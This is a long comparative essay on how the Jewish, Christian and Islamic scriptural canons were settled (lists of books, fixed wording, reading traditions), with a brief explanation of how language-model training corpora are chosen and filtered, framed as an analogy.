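# How scriptural canons were closed, and whether AI training corpora are chosen the same way

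## What it means to close a canon and to choose a training corpus

A scriptural canon is the list of writings that a religious community treats as authoritative. Judaism, Christianity and Islam each have one, and each eventually stopped adding to it. Historians have disputed both parts of the usual account, which contrasts the Bible with the Quran. In that account, Jews and Christians copied, read aloud and quoted certain books for generations before official lists appeared, while Uthman, the third caliph, gave Muslims their standard text and ordered other copies destroyed.

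Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also select texts when they decide what goes into the very large body of writing a model learns from. The rabbis, the bishops and the caliph were not all deciding the same kind of thing, so we need to distinguish their decisions before asking whether the developers' choices look more like the slow selection of the Bible's books or more like the caliph's order.

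### Scripture, canon and closure

Scripture is writing that a community holds sacred, usually because its members believe that God inspired or revealed it. The biblical scholar Collins stresses in *From Tradition to Canon* that a community confers canonical status on a text, rather than the status being inherent in it. The same book can therefore belong to one canon but not another. Samaritans accept only the five books of the Torah. Jews count twenty-four books, Protestants divide the same material into thirty-nine, and Catholic and Orthodox Christians include more. Lim (2022) observes in *How was the Canon formed?* that each group nevertheless calls its own collection "the Bible" and not "a Bible".

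The word "canon" goes back to a Semitic term for a reed. Greek speakers borrowed it for measuring rods, then for standards of any sort, and also for lists. The encyclopedia article *Canon* distinguishes two surviving senses. A text can be canonical because people treat it as a norm or because it is on a fixed list. Christians treated sayings of Jesus as binding long before church decisions in the fourth century delimited a list of books, so a historian who uses the first sense will date the Christian canon much earlier than one who uses the second. Some disagreements over dates are little more than this difference in definition. The list is the more useful sense for comparing communities, and Lim also treats it as the essential feature of a canon.

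The vocabulary is also Christian in origin. Hughes and McCutcheon, in *Canon*, point out that scholars of religion took a term that mattered to one group of believers and now apply it to everybody. Davies, in *Loose Canons*, complains that scholars have judged Jewish canons by the Christian example of a closed, authoritative list. The rabbis asked which books "defile the hands", a category of ritual purity, and Muslim interpreters did not traditionally call the Quran a canon. All three communities did mark off certain writings from the rest, so the word remains usable, but the three boundaries may not have served the same purpose.

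A canon is closed once its community stops adding to it or removing from it. The philosopher Moshe Halbertal contrasts open and sealed canons in *People of the Book* (1997), which Hershman excerpts for a synagogue class in *The Canon* (2012). Legislation is open, since a new law can bind as firmly as the old ones, while the Bible is sealed, so no new text can join it as an equal. Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Canonization and interpretation* calls closing the most important part of a canon.

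Lim is rightly more cautious about closure. He compares the closing of the rabbinic canon to the formation of a scholarly consensus, in which most people accept the list but some continue to object. If closure required everyone to accept the list, the biblical canon would still be open.

### Which books, which wording, which reading

People who speak of "fixing" a scripture may mean agreeing on its list of books, settling the text of those books, or, for Hebrew and Arabic scriptures, deciding how to read the written text aloud. Halbertal distinguishes agreement on the list from the moment when the books reached a relatively stable text.

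The choice of wording arises because hand-copied manuscripts of the same book differ. Codification means fixing the wording of a text in a standard written form, and a variant is a wording of a passage that differs from the standard one. For example, in the traditional Hebrew text of Exodus 10:5, the locusts of the plague eat every tree that grows in the field. In the Samaritan version, they eat the grass of the land and the fruit of the trees. A fragment from the Dead Sea Scrolls, the ancient manuscripts found in the Judaean desert from 1947 onward, matches the Samaritan version. Geza Vermes, whose discussion Hershman also reprints, sees no doctrinal weight in the difference. People who debate the wording of this verse do not dispute that Exodus belongs in the Bible.

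The earliest Quran manuscripts have no vowel signs, and they often lack the dots that tell one consonant from another. Van Putten (2024), in *Textual Criticism of the Quran*, gives the example of the letters for b, t and th, which differ only in their dots. Scholars call the consonantal text without these marks the rasm. A reading (in Arabic, qiraa) is a transmitted way of vocalising and reciting it.

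*Variant Qur'anic Readings Before and After Ibn Mujāhid* (Melchert, 2025) describes how Qutrub, a grammarian of the early ninth century, dealt with Quran 10:11, a verse that raises both issues. Most reciters put the verb in the passive. Two early authorities put it in the active, which takes different vowels but fits the same rasm. Ibn Masud, a companion of Muhammad, also had an active verb, but in a form that does not fit the standard rasm. The first two versions are therefore different readings of the same rasm, while Ibn Masud's is a variant in the wording. Reciters could no longer use his version by Qutrub's day, but it still helped to justify the minority who preferred the active.

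With the decisions kept apart, a rough chronology looks like this:

| | Which books | Which wording | Which reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew Bible | Largely settled by about 100 CE; other datings run from the fifth century BCE to about 200 CE | No single date; the traditional text is close to some manuscripts of about 200 BCE | Scribes called Masoretes add vowel signs and chant marks, 7th to 11th centuries |
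| New Testament | Church decisions of the fourth century; Bishop Athanasius lists the present 27 books in 367 | Not yet standard in the fourth and fifth centuries | A minor issue, since Greek writes its vowels |
| Quran | A single book, assembled after Muhammad's death in 632; some early copies reportedly had a few chapters more or fewer | Standard rasm, traditionally under Uthman (reigned 644–656) | Ibn Mujahid (died 936) surveys seven readers; most Muslims now accept ten readings |

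Several of these dates are contested. The date of 100 CE for the Hebrew Bible is Lim's, and the older textbook answer, a council at Jamnia around 90 CE, no longer commands agreement. For the Quran, *When did the consonantal skeleton of the Quran reach closure?* (2014) examines a rival view on which the text stayed open to significant revision until about 700. (That title applies "closure" to wording, where codification would be the more exact term.)

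The table also shows that the popular contrast compares the choice of books in the Bible's history with the choice of wording in the Quran's, and mistakes the difference between those choices for a difference between the religions. Fourth-century Christians had a list of books but no equivalent of Uthman's standard text. Uthman did not have twenty or thirty separate books to accept or refuse, and his text did not settle how it should be read. Almost three centuries later, Ibn Mujahid was still surveying the variant readings of seven earlier specialists. Melchert thinks he probably did not mean those seven as an exclusive list, although others were treating them as one before the end of the tenth century.

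### What a training corpus is

None of the scholars named so far was writing about machine learning, so applying their terms to AI is an analogy they did not make.

A training corpus is the body of text from which a language model learns in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. Web pages usually make up much of it, along with books, scientific papers and computer code, and a recent corpus can run to trillions of words. Software first splits the text into tokens, each of them a word or a piece of one. The model then takes in a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares this guess with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual token becomes slightly more probable. In symbols, pretraining lowers the average, over the whole corpus, of

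$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability that the model gave it on the strength of the tokens before it. Nobody enters facts or opinions by hand. What the model has absorbed by the end of pretraining, it has absorbed because doing so improved its guesses about this particular body of text.

Proportions therefore matter as well as contents. Suppose that a phrase occurs a thousand times in the corpus, that the same word follows it nine hundred times, and that nothing earlier in the text helps to tell the cases apart. A model then scores best under the formula if it gives that word a probability of 0.9. If the developer had kept documents with a different proportion, the best probability would be different too. In this sense, choosing a corpus means choosing what a model learns. The developer's control is incomplete, however,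 because models generalise. Even if a developer drops every document on a topic, the model may still infer a good deal about it from related texts.

Filtering removes documents from the corpus by rule, by hand or with a classifier (a program that scores each document). A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives. Post-training teaches it to answer questions and decline some requests, for instance by training it further on examples of good replies or on people's ratings of the model's own replies. It can also change which of the views found in the corpus the model will express. If a chatbot expresses only a narrow range of opinions, the cause may be the corpus or what the developer did afterwards.

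Halbertal's introduction, which Sinai 6000's *Must Read* reprints in part, distinguishes normative canons, such as legal codes, which people obey, from formative canons, which people teach, read and interpret, and which give them a shared vocabulary. The Talmud, a compilation of rabbinic law and debate, is both for traditional Jews. If a training corpus is a canon at all, it could only be a formative one. No developer expects a model to obey the web pages in its corpus, which constantly contradict one another, and no one reveres them. Filtering a corpus means deciding which documents belong in it. In that one respect it is closer to choosing the biblical books than to fixing the Quran's wording, whatever one concludes about the power behind it.

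### Five questions and two accounts

Cases this different need common questions, and five will serve.

1. Who decided? Davies holds that religious canons come from people who identified themselves as a religion's leaders, such as rabbis and bishops, and not from believers at large.
2. By what criterion? Stated criteria deserve some suspicion. Rabbinic tradition required that a book be divinely inspired and held that prophecy had ceased in the Persian period, which ruled out anything later. Halbertal suggests that the reasoning may have run the other way, with the rabbis dating the end of prophecy so as to keep additions out.
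3. What happened to the writings left outside? Destruction is only one possible fate. The wisdom book of Ben Sira missed the rabbinic list and survives in Catholic and Orthodox Bibles. The Jewish work known as 4 Ezra, from around the end of the first century, even describes twenty-four books for the public and seventy more for the wise alone.
4. How did anyone enforce the decision? Rabbi Aqiba denied a place in the world to come to anyone who read "outside" books. That is a serious threat to a believer, but it is a different thing from an official who collects and burns copies.
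5. Could later generations revise it? The rabbinic debates that survive concern proposals to remove books already on the list, and according to Halbertal none of the proposals succeeded. Protestants of the sixteenth century did drop books that Catholics kept. A developer can assemble a new corpus for the next model.

There are two rival accounts of how canons form. In formation by use, copying, reading aloud and quotation settle what counts as authoritative, and lists come later. In formation by decree, an authority fixes the list or the wording and suppresses alternatives.

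Davies supports both. Ancient scrolls generally did not last long, so a work survived only if people kept copying it. He considers copying and archiving the real substance of canon-making, and calls the formal list "a final flourish". He also calls the same activity elitist and authoritarian, and says that canons are typically imposed. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the scribes who did the copying were a small class largely cut off from the rest of the population, and through their habits of use they already exercised power over what everyone else would inherit.

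The two accounts predict different evidence. If use settled a canon, quotations and many copies of a book should appear before any list names it, the list should contain few surprises, and the unlisted books should fade slowly. If a decree settled it, there should be a named authority, a datable act and an abrupt change in the manuscripts soon afterwards. But a prudent ruler will decree what most people already use, so the copies and quotations of the winning text will look much the same on either account. The better evidence is what happened to the texts that only a minority used.

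## How the Hebrew Bible's list of books was settled

No ancient writer describes how Jews arrived at their canon. Historians reconstruct it from manuscripts, quotations and a few remarks about how many books there were. Many of them now think that books became canonical mainly because Jews used them, and Timothy Lim's account is a good guide to this view. The Dead Sea Scrolls specialist Sidnie White Crawford (2015), in *Canon Forum*, treats his account as typical of a "new consensus".

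### Lim's majority canon

Lim thinks that Jews had no single canon before the Romans destroyed the Jerusalem Temple in 70 CE. Different groups had different collections of what he calls authoritative scriptures, writings that a group accepted and used without drawing up a closed list. The Samaritans accepted only the Torah, and he thinks the Greek-speaking Jews of Alexandria did too. The communities behind the Dead Sea Scrolls revered most of what is now the Hebrew Bible, as well as Enoch and Jubilees, which retells Genesis and part of Exodus. The Pharisees, a movement especially careful about purity and tithing, had the same books that Jews have today.

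After 70 CE, a circle of teachers gathered at Yavneh (Jamnia in Greek) and began the work that produced rabbinic Judaism. Lim argues that most of them were Pharisees, and that the Pharisees' collection therefore became the canon of all Judaism. He calls this the majority canon and says it grew "bottom-up". Jews had no equivalent of a church council, and the Temple kept some scrolls, but not to prescribe a list.

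In *The Canon(s) of the Jewish Scriptures*, a review of Lim's 2013 book on the subject, Gallagher thinks something like this is probably correct but doubts that we know about the earlier diversity. The surviving Alexandrian writers concentrate almost entirely on the Torah, and Lim infers that they had no other scripture, but they may have had less occasion to discuss other books. The claim of diversity should rest on the Samaritans and the Dead Sea Scrolls, which are stronger evidence.

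Lim compares the closure of the canon to a scholarly consensus. Nobody votes on a consensus, and it rarely has a date. A scholar can know what the consensus is and still reject it, and one person's dissent does not reopen the question for everyone else. In the same way, second-century rabbis could argue about Ecclesiastes without putting Genesis or Isaiah in doubt.

The comparison is limited because scholars are supposed to agree on the basis of shared evidence, whereas Lim does not think the Pharisees measured books against any external standard. He asks how Exodus differs from Jubilees, since both recount the giving of the law at Sinai and regulate the festivals. The rabbis held that their books were inspired, but other communities believed the same of theirs. Lim therefore prefers to say that the biblical books resemble one another as relatives do, through a combination of traits, none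 of them unique to the Bible.

### Use before there were lists

People were quoting and copying the books of the Hebrew Bible before anyone counted them, as we would expect if use settled the canon. Ben Sira, a Jerusalem sage who wrote between 196 and 175 BCE, ends his book with a long poem praising Israel's heroes. By Lim's count, the poem draws on every book of the Hebrew Bible except Ruth, the Song of Songs, Esther and Daniel. Ben Sira's grandson, who translated the work into Greek later that century, refers three times in his preface to the law and the prophets. Each time he adds a third group under a different name, such as "the other books of our ancestors" or "the rest of the books". He evidently had two familiar categories and an open-ended third, where he hoped readers would place his grandfather's book.

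The Dead Sea Scrolls are the remains of about 900 to 1,000 manuscripts and include at least a piece of every book of the Hebrew Bible except Esther. A community may own a book without revering it, so Lim looks at how the sect's writers quote. They introduce quotations with formulas such as "as it is written" only for books that later entered the canon. Yet the Damascus Document, one of the sect's rule books, refers readers to Jubilees for the correct explanation of the times and festivals in the law of Moses. The sect's commentaries on the prophets are based on the claim that God had revealed the true interpretation to its leader. Texts had different degrees of authority, and in practice the interpretation often determined what the older text was taken to mean.

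The apostle Paul, a Pharisee by training, wrote his letters in the mid-first century CE. Lim finds quotations in them from every book in the Pharisaic collection except the Song of Songs, Ruth, Esther and Ezra-Nehemiah.

Esther is missing from all three bodies of evidence, and Ruth and the Song of Songs are missing from two. Later rabbis argued about four books, these three and Ecclesiastes. We should expect the books with the thinnest record of early use to be disputed if use made a book secure, although Ecclesiastes was disputed despite its better record. Short books may also be missing because they give an author less to quote and leave fewer fragments in a cave.

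Knowing which books ended up in the Bible can distort how scholars read earlier evidence. Mroczek gives the example of an Aramaic fragment from the Dead Sea Scrolls that scholars named "Proto-Esther". It is set at the Persian court but contains no name or event from Esther. Scholars made the connection because they were looking for Esther, the only book of the Hebrew Bible missing from the scrolls. Mroczek doubts that ancient readers thought of sacred writing as a collection with fixed limits. A psalms scroll from the same caves credits King David with 4,050 compositions, far more than any scribe could have owned.

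Crawford accepts the warning for vague phrases such as "the writings of David" but not for the Torah. Two of the scrolls were complete copies of the Torah in the first century BCE, so its limits were already fairly firm. Her distinction seems right, since the core of the later canon was settled long before the books at its margins.

### Twenty-two, twenty-four and twenty-seven books

The first counts of the books appear near the end of the first century CE. The Jewish historian Josephus, defending his people against Greek critics, boasts that Jews have only twenty-two books, not thousands that conflict with one another. Five are by Moses, thirteen are by prophets, and four contain hymns and instruction. In the story told in 4 Ezra, written at about the same time, the scriptures have been lost and God restores them through Ezra as twenty-four public books and seventy secret ones.

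Josephus's count of twenty-two books and 4 Ezra's count of twenty-four can describe the same collection. Jerome, who translated the Bible into Latin, explained around 390 that most Jews counted Ruth with Judges and Lamentations with Jeremiah, while some counted them separately. But neither Josephus nor 4 Ezra names the books, and Mroczek takes both numbers as symbols of completeness that came before any particular list. The Hebrew alphabet has twenty-two letters and the Greek alphabet has twenty-four. The Posen Library's *From Collection to Canon* points out that the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* also have twenty-four books each.

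That objection works well for 4 Ezra, where the seventy secret books are plainly not an inventory. It works less well for Josephus, because a writer who wanted only a symbolic number would not need to divide the books into groups of five, thirteen and four. Josephus may still have chosen a way of counting that produced a pleasing total, and he had an obvious motive for exaggerating how much Jews agreed.

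The Bryennios list of about 150 CE names the books, so there is no doubt about which ones it means. It is a catalogue of Jewish origin that survives in a Christian manuscript. It has twenty-seven entries, partly because it splits books such as Samuel and Kings in two, but Lim concludes that its contents are the same as the rabbinic canon's.

The Mishnah, the rabbis' legal collection of about 200 CE, contains no list of scriptural books. Under its rules, "holy scriptures" defile the hands, and the rabbis who framed these rules assumed that everyone knew which books these were. The Mishnah records disagreement over two, Ecclesiastes and the Song of Songs. Rabbi Aqiba protests that nobody in Israel ever disputed the Song of Songs, although the same passage records a dispute about it.

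The earliest list in rabbinic literature is in the tractate Bava Batra of the Babylonian Talmud. The rabbis are discussing how partners should divide joint property, which leads them to scrolls of scripture and then to the order in which a scribe should copy the books. They name eight books of Prophets and eleven of Writings, and take the five books of the Torah for granted, which makes twenty-four. They were probably not issuing a canon, since the list comes up only as a digression in a discussion of property.

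### The council at Jamnia

For much of the twentieth century, the standard account was that a council of rabbis at Jamnia closed the canon in about 90 CE. The idea goes back to the historian Heinrich Graetz, in *Kohelet oder der Salomonische Prediger*, an 1871 translation of Ecclesiastes with an appendix on the book's place in the canon. Lim says Graetz was the first to call the gathering a council, and suspects that he may have taken the idea from Spinoza.

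Graetz's own theory was more complicated than the one he is famous for. He thought that Pharisees and Sadducees assembled the Writings in 65 CE, that a synod at Jamnia later completed them, and that the canon closed for good only with the Mishnah, which he dated to 189. Later scholars proposed that the canon closed in three stages, the Torah around 500 BCE, the Prophets in the third or fourth century BCE, and the Writings at Jamnia.

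The evidence for the last stage was chiefly the dispute over Ecclesiastes and the Song of Songs. Shirokov and Lizorkin-Eyzenberg explain in *Council of Jamnia and Old Testament Canon* that the phrase "on that day" in the rabbinic reports suggested a single session, and that the idea of such a session was modeled on Christian councils. That was the day the rabbis installed Eleazar ben Azariah as head of their academy. According to a later Talmudic story, they had just deposed his predecessor, Gamaliel, for trying to impose his will on them, so it would have been strange for them to start issuing decrees that day.

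Robert Newman, an evangelical scholar, surveyed the Talmudic passages in *The Council of Jamnia and the Old Testament Canon* (1983) and found no real evidence of a council or of any binding decision about the canon. Shaye Cohen adds in *The Significance of Yavneh* that everything we know about the gathering at Yavneh (Jamnia) comes from works completed at least a century later. In his reading, the rabbis there did not expel heretical books from the canon or burn any.

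Scholars have also come to doubt the accounts of the earlier stages. They had dated the closing of the Torah by a supposed Samaritan breakaway in the fifth century BCE, on the theory that the Samaritans took the canon of the day with them. Leading specialists now regard the Samaritans as descendants of the northern Israelites, so the breakaway may never have happened. Crawford says that very few scholars, if any, still believe that the rabbis at Yavneh (Jamnia) fixed the canon. Lewis (2001), in *Jamnia After Forty Years*, nevertheless found that standard reference works still repeated the idea of a council there.

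### Rival dates

Without the council, scholars' proposed dates span about six centuries. Andrew Steinmann thinks the whole canon was closed by the end of the fifth century BCE. Roger Beckwith thinks the Torah closed first and the remaining books followed in the second century BCE. John Barton once argued that the canon was still open in New Testament times and beyond, but now favours the first century CE. Lim thinks it was more or less complete by 100 CE. Philip Alexander prefers about 200 CE, arguing that the rabbis were then reacting to the growing power of Christianity and to Christian efforts to define their own canon.

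Gallagher observes that much of this disagreement is over the word "canon". Some scholars use it once the main contents are secure, and others only once the exact limits are fixed. But the dispute is not only about definitions. Anyone who prefers the earliest dates has to explain why Ben Sira's grandson still left his third category open. Alexander has the opposite problem, because Josephus was boasting of a limited collection a hundred years before the Christian pressure that is supposed to have produced one. That pressure might explain why rabbis wrote a list down, but it does not explain well which books were on it. If "canon" means a list that most rabbis accepted, Lim's date fits the evidence best.

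### How much was imposed?

Davies objects that the "use" in these accounts was never everybody's use. In ancient Judah, scribes kept the archives, wrote the histories and composed the predictions, which Davies describes as control of the present, the past and the future. He suggests that even less official books, such as Ruth, Esther and Jonah, became classics partly because teachers used them in schools, as teachers of Hebrew still do. He adds that formal lists typically come from an age anxious to define a culture it has already lost. The first Jewish counts of the books fit that description well, since they date from the decades after the Temple fell.

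He is right about who was involved. Lim's "majority" is a majority of the teachers who founded rabbinic Judaism. The process took place among scholars, so "bottom-up" overstates popular involvement. The evidence that ordinary Jews followed the Pharisees comes largely from Josephus, who claimed to be a Pharisee himself. The Pharisaic majority among the rabbis is also an inference. Cohen thinks most of the rabbis were probably Pharisees or their descendants, but he notes that the early rabbis never call themselves Pharisees, and he describes Yavneh as a "grand coalition".

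The claim that the scholars imposed their canon on anyone needs further evidence. The best evidence that they tried to is Aqiba's denial of the world to come to readers of "outside" books. He was clearly drawing a boundary, and he assumed that his hearers knew where it lay. But the punishment he threatened was in the next life. Cohen finds that the rabbis likewise might deny a heretic a share in the world to come but did not expel him from the people of Israel. We know of no one confiscating the outside books.

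A ban on reading could still have led to the loss of books. If Davies is right that scrolls lasted only as long as people copied them, a book could disappear simply because teachers discouraged students from reading it. That might help explain why Christian copyists preserved Jubilees and Enoch and the rabbis did not. It cannot be the whole explanation, because rabbis went on quoting Ben Sira long after his book was left off the list.

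The reported proposals to withdraw books are stronger evidence against Davies's view. According to the Babylonian Talmud, the sages wanted to withdraw Ecclesiastes because it contradicts itself, but kept it because it begins and ends with words of Torah. They also considered withdrawing Ezekiel, because its rules conflict with the Torah's. The scholar Hananiah ben Hezekiah reportedly shut himself in an upper room with three hundred jars of lamp oil and worked until he had reconciled the two.

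These are later stories, and the details may be legend. In them, the sages resolved their problem with a book by reinterpreting it, as people do when they have inherited a text that they cannot easily drop. Leaders who were free to choose the books would presumably have removed at least one. But a successful withdrawal might have left no story behind, so the record may be biased towards failed attempts to remove a book.

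### One Hebrew text after 70 CE

A decree looks most likely for the wording of the books. Before 70 CE, Hebrew manuscripts of the same book could differ considerably. Crawford says that a recognisable Deuteronomy existed by the third century BCE, but no single Jeremiah, Daniel or Psalms. By the end of the first century CE, Jews were using a single text, the proto-Masoretic text, the consonantal forerunner of the traditional Hebrew Bible. Many scholars, perhaps most, infer that the leaders who took charge after the destruction of the Temple deliberately standardised the wording.

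Emanuel Tov (2017), in *Socio-Religious Background and Stabilization*, disagrees, and his main evidence is where the manuscripts come from. All the biblical texts from Masada, the fortress where Jewish rebels held out against Rome, and from the refuges of the later Bar Kokhba revolt follow the proto-Masoretic text. Among the biblical texts from Qumran, the site of the Dead Sea Scrolls caves, only one set of tefillin, the small boxes of scriptural passages that Jews wear in prayer, follows it. Even the closest Qumran manuscripts differ from the proto-Masoretic text in up to a tenth of their words.

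Scribes wrote the Masada scrolls between about 50 BCE and 30 CE, and their texts are already uniform, so a decree after the Temple fell in 70 CE did not produce the uniformity. The texts from Masada and Qumran differ because the rebels at Masada followed the religious guidance of the rabbis' predecessors and the Qumran community did not.

Tov attributes the later uniformity to what happened to the groups. The Qumran texts ended up in the caves and fell out of use. Samaritans kept their own version of the Torah and Christians kept the Greek translation, but neither group was still considered part of Judaism. Only one Jewish group remained, so its text was the only one still used within Judaism, a stability Tov calls accidental.

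The quality of the text supports him. The traditional text of Samuel has many errors that the Qumran and Greek versions lack, and an editor comparing manuscripts would surely have corrected some of them. Psalms is also inconsistent in how it names God. Two of its five parts usually use *elohim*, while the other three use YHWH. Tov concludes that whoever assembled the model copy probably had only one candidate for each book. However, a rabbinic commentary on Deuteronomy records a tradition that the Temple kept three Torah scrolls, which people compared to establish the best reading. Even if that is accurate, it concerns only the Torah and a time before the Temple fell.

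The Hebrew text became uniform partly through choice. Tov's argument explains why the other texts disappeared from Judaism, but not why the rebels at Masada had only one text. Tov says they used the text their spiritual leaders had embraced. For generations, leaders had therefore influenced which text one group used, while the war and the separation from Samaritans and Christians removed the alternatives outside that group. The Roman army did more to make the Hebrew text uniform than any rabbi is known to have done, but it did so without regard to the wording.

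The list of books probably owes something to the same accident. The people who treated Jubilees as an authority were not among the majority at Yavneh, while the Samaritans used a shorter Bible and the Christians a longer one. The remaining books were close to common ground, since the Qumran community had also revered most of the Pharisees' books. The rabbis could therefore agree on a list without forcing many books on anyone, partly because the Jews most likely to ask for more were no longer taking part.

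## How the New Testament's list of books was settled

The first Christians used the Jewish Bible, usually in Greek translation. In the 50s CE, Paul began writing to the churches he had founded, and the gospels came later, probably between the 70s and the 90s. The first known list of exactly the present twenty-seven books dates from 367. Many Christian writings survive from the three centuries in between, so historians can follow the growth of the New Testament in more detail than that of the Hebrew Bible.

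### Paul's letters and the four gospels

The Second Letter of Peter, which most scholars think Peter did not write, is the earliest known Christian text to call Paul's letters scripture. It says that ignorant people twist them "as they do the other scriptures". Grant, in *A Historical Introduction to the New Testament*, concludes that somebody had already collected Paul's letters. He also thinks the collection included the letters to Timothy, because 2 Peter credits Paul with the idea that God's patience brings salvation, which appears in 1 Timothy. That is less certain, since Paul says something similar in Romans. The biblical scholar John Barton, in an essay for the British Academy, dates 2 Peter to the late first century, but many others date it to the second.

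At first, Christians valued the New Testament writings without treating them as scripture. They introduced quotations from the Jewish scriptures with "it is written". Barton finds that they did not yet use such formulas for the letters and gospels, even though some early second-century writers quoted these newer books more often than the older ones. Christians also copied their own books into codices, which had pages like a modern book and were then regarded more as notebooks than as literature. Some Christians may not have needed these books at all. Grant accepts Helmut Koester's argument that several of the earliest Christian writers outside the New Testament took their sayings of Jesus from oral tradition, not from written gospels.

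By about 180, Irenaeus, the bishop of Lyon, was insisting on exactly four gospels because the world has four corners and the Revelation of John has four living creatures. He was arguing with groups that preferred a single gospel, and his contemporary Tatian wove the four into one. Around 190, Serapion, the bishop of Antioch, had some difficulty displacing a Gospel of Peter. Grant suggests that Irenaeus could use such a weak argument because he did not really need to prove the point, but that conclusion seems hasty given these alternatives to the four gospels.

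Still, no fifth gospel came close to the four in standing. Barton says that early Christian writers quoted the others far less, and that almost all of them were written much later, with the possible exception of the Gospel of Thomas, a collection of Jesus's sayings. Irenaeus was less clear about books other than the gospels. He treated the Shepherd of Hermas, a popular book of visions, as scripture, and he never mentioned James, Jude or 2 Peter. Because Irenaeus wanted as wide a range of books as the faith allowed, Grant thinks he did not know these three.

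### Marcion's shorter canon

Marcion, a Christian whom the Roman church expelled in 144, decided on a canon for himself. He held that Christianity was entirely new and that Paul was the only apostle who had understood Jesus. He rejected the Jewish scriptures and replaced them with a single gospel, which was a shortened version of Luke, and ten of Paul's letters. He added his own *Antitheses*, which listed contradictions between the Old Testament and the Christian books. He cut whatever he thought Jewish-minded editors had added, so he chose the wording as well as the books.

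Some historians, most famously Adolf von Harnack, have credited Marcion with the idea of a New Testament, which other Christians adopted in self-defence. Grant thinks instead that Christians already had authoritative books, and that Marcion made them use those books more carefully and include more of them. A church that read four gospels, Acts and the letters to Timothy and Titus alongside Romans and Galatians could not easily reduce Jesus or Paul to one doctrine. Irenaeus was the first writer to make extensive use of Acts and the letters to Timothy and Titus, which fits Grant's theory, although anyone who wanted to refute Marcion would have used those books whether or not they were considered authoritative.

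Christians were also tempted to drop books that their opponents liked. Montanus, who founded a prophetic movement in the mid-second century, claimed to be the helper whom Jesus promises in the Gospel of John. Some of his critics then denied that the apostle John had written that gospel. Others tried to get Revelation rejected because Montanus's followers relied on it. Both attempts failed because the books had too many other readers, much as the rabbis' proposals to withdraw Ezekiel and Ecclesiastes had failed.

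### The Muratorian list and Eusebius's classes

In 1740, the Italian scholar Ludovico Muratori published part of a Latin list of Christian books from a manuscript of the seventh or eighth century. The list's unknown author accepts four gospels, Acts, thirteen letters of Paul, Jude, two letters of John and the Revelation of John. He also accepts the Wisdom of Solomon and a Revelation of Peter, though he says some Christians will not let that Revelation be read in church. He does not mention Hebrews, James or either letter of Peter. He rejects two letters that he says someone forged in Paul's name to support Marcion.

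Scholars usually date the list to about 170 to 200, mainly because its author says that Hermas wrote the Shepherd very recently, in our own times, while Hermas's brother Pius was bishop of Rome, which was around 150. Albert Sundberg in 1973 and Geoffrey Hahneman in 1992 argued instead that the list came from the eastern Mediterranean in the fourth century. They took "our times" to mean any time after the apostles, and they pointed out that the other comparable lists date from the fourth century. The absence of Hebrews favors the early date, because Grant finds that Roman writers of about 200 did not accept the letter. The absence of 1 Peter is strange at any date, and a copyist may have dropped a line.

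If Sundberg and Hahneman are right, Christians used most of these books as scripture for more than a century before anyone outside Marcion's church is known to have drawn up such a list, as we would expect if the canon formed through use. If the earlier date is right, someone was already excluding books by name within about sixty years of Marcion's expulsion. The quotations in Irenaeus and other writers are good evidence of use in either case, but the earlier date would allow a larger role for deliberate selection.

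Eusebius, the bishop of Caesarea, finished his *Church History* around 325. He classified books largely by whether earlier churchmen had used them:

- Accepted books were the four gospels, Acts, Paul's letters, 1 John and 1 Peter. He added Revelation, "if it seems right".
- Disputed books, which most Christians nevertheless knew, were James, Jude, 2 Peter, and 2 and 3 John.
- Rejected books included the Shepherd, the Acts of Paul, the Revelation of Peter, the Letter of Barnabas and the Teaching of the Apostles. He listed the Revelation of John here as well, again for those who thought it right.

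Eusebius listed works such as the gospels of Peter and Thomas separately, as heretical fictions. Elsewhere he counted Hebrews among Paul's letters. If we do the same and count Revelation as accepted despite the doubts about it, his accepted and disputed books total twenty-seven. On this count, he had identified all the books of the later canon some forty years before Athanasius, but he did not tell churches that they had to accept them all.

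The Biblical Archaeology Society calls the process gradual and "grassroots" and says it moved at different speeds in different parts of the empire. It points readers to Eusebius for the earliest reflections on the process. His evidence fits that description well, since he was reporting what churches read, and they did not all read the same books.

### Athanasius's list and the churches that differed

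Every year after Epiphany, the bishop of Alexandria wrote to his churches to announce the dates of Lent and Easter. The Christian History Institute's *367 Athanasius Defines the New Testament* notes that bishops also used these letters for other business. In his letter for 367 (*From Letter 39*), Bishop Athanasius listed the books of the New Testament: the four gospels, Acts, the seven letters of James, Peter, John and Jude, fourteen letters of Paul including Hebrews, and Revelation. He wrote "Let no man add to these" and also forbade removing any.

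He also named some books outside the canon that newcomers to the church could read, including the Shepherd and the Teaching of the Apostles. He distinguished these from the apocryphal books, which he said heretics wrote and backdated to deceive simple people.

Athanasius's authority probably doesn't explain why his New Testament list prevailed, because his Old Testament list did not. He left Esther out of the Old Testament, placing it among the books for newcomers, and included Baruch. Jews, Catholics, Protestants and Orthodox Christians all have Esther in their Bibles today. His New Testament list already agreed more closely than his Old Testament list with what other churches were reading.

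Even in Alexandria, Christians did not immediately settle on the same books. Didymus the Blind, who taught there until the end of the fourth century, continued to quote the Shepherd and the Letter of Barnabas as authorities, as Bart Ehrman showed in 1983. The same two books follow Revelation in Codex Sinaiticus, a Greek Bible from the fourth century. Codex Alexandrinus, from the fifth, contains two letters attributed to Clement of Rome. The owners of these Bibles evidently saw no need to keep such books out, though binding them with the scriptures does not prove that the owners ranked them equally.

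The table compares the uncertain books in three lists and in the Peshitta, the standard Syriac Bible:

| | Muratorian list | Eusebius, about 325 | Athanasius, 367 | Peshitta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrews | Absent | Accepted, with doubts at Rome | In | In |
| James | Absent | Disputed | In | In |
| 1 Peter | Absent | Accepted | In | In |
| 2 Peter | Absent | Disputed | In | Absent |
| 2 and 3 John | Probably 2 John only | Disputed | In | Absent |
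| Jude | In | Disputed | In | Absent |
| Revelation of John | In | Accepted or rejected | In | Absent |
| Shepherd of Hermas | For private reading | Rejected | For newcomers | Absent |

The Peshitta's New Testament had twenty-two books, and some fourth-century Syriac writers accepted even fewer. Grant describes their position as a reaction against the growth of the canon. He also finds that every eastern writer outside Alexandria rejected Revelation in the fourth century, and that many Greek-speaking Christians still doubted it in the ninth. He knows of no time when the East Syrians accepted it.

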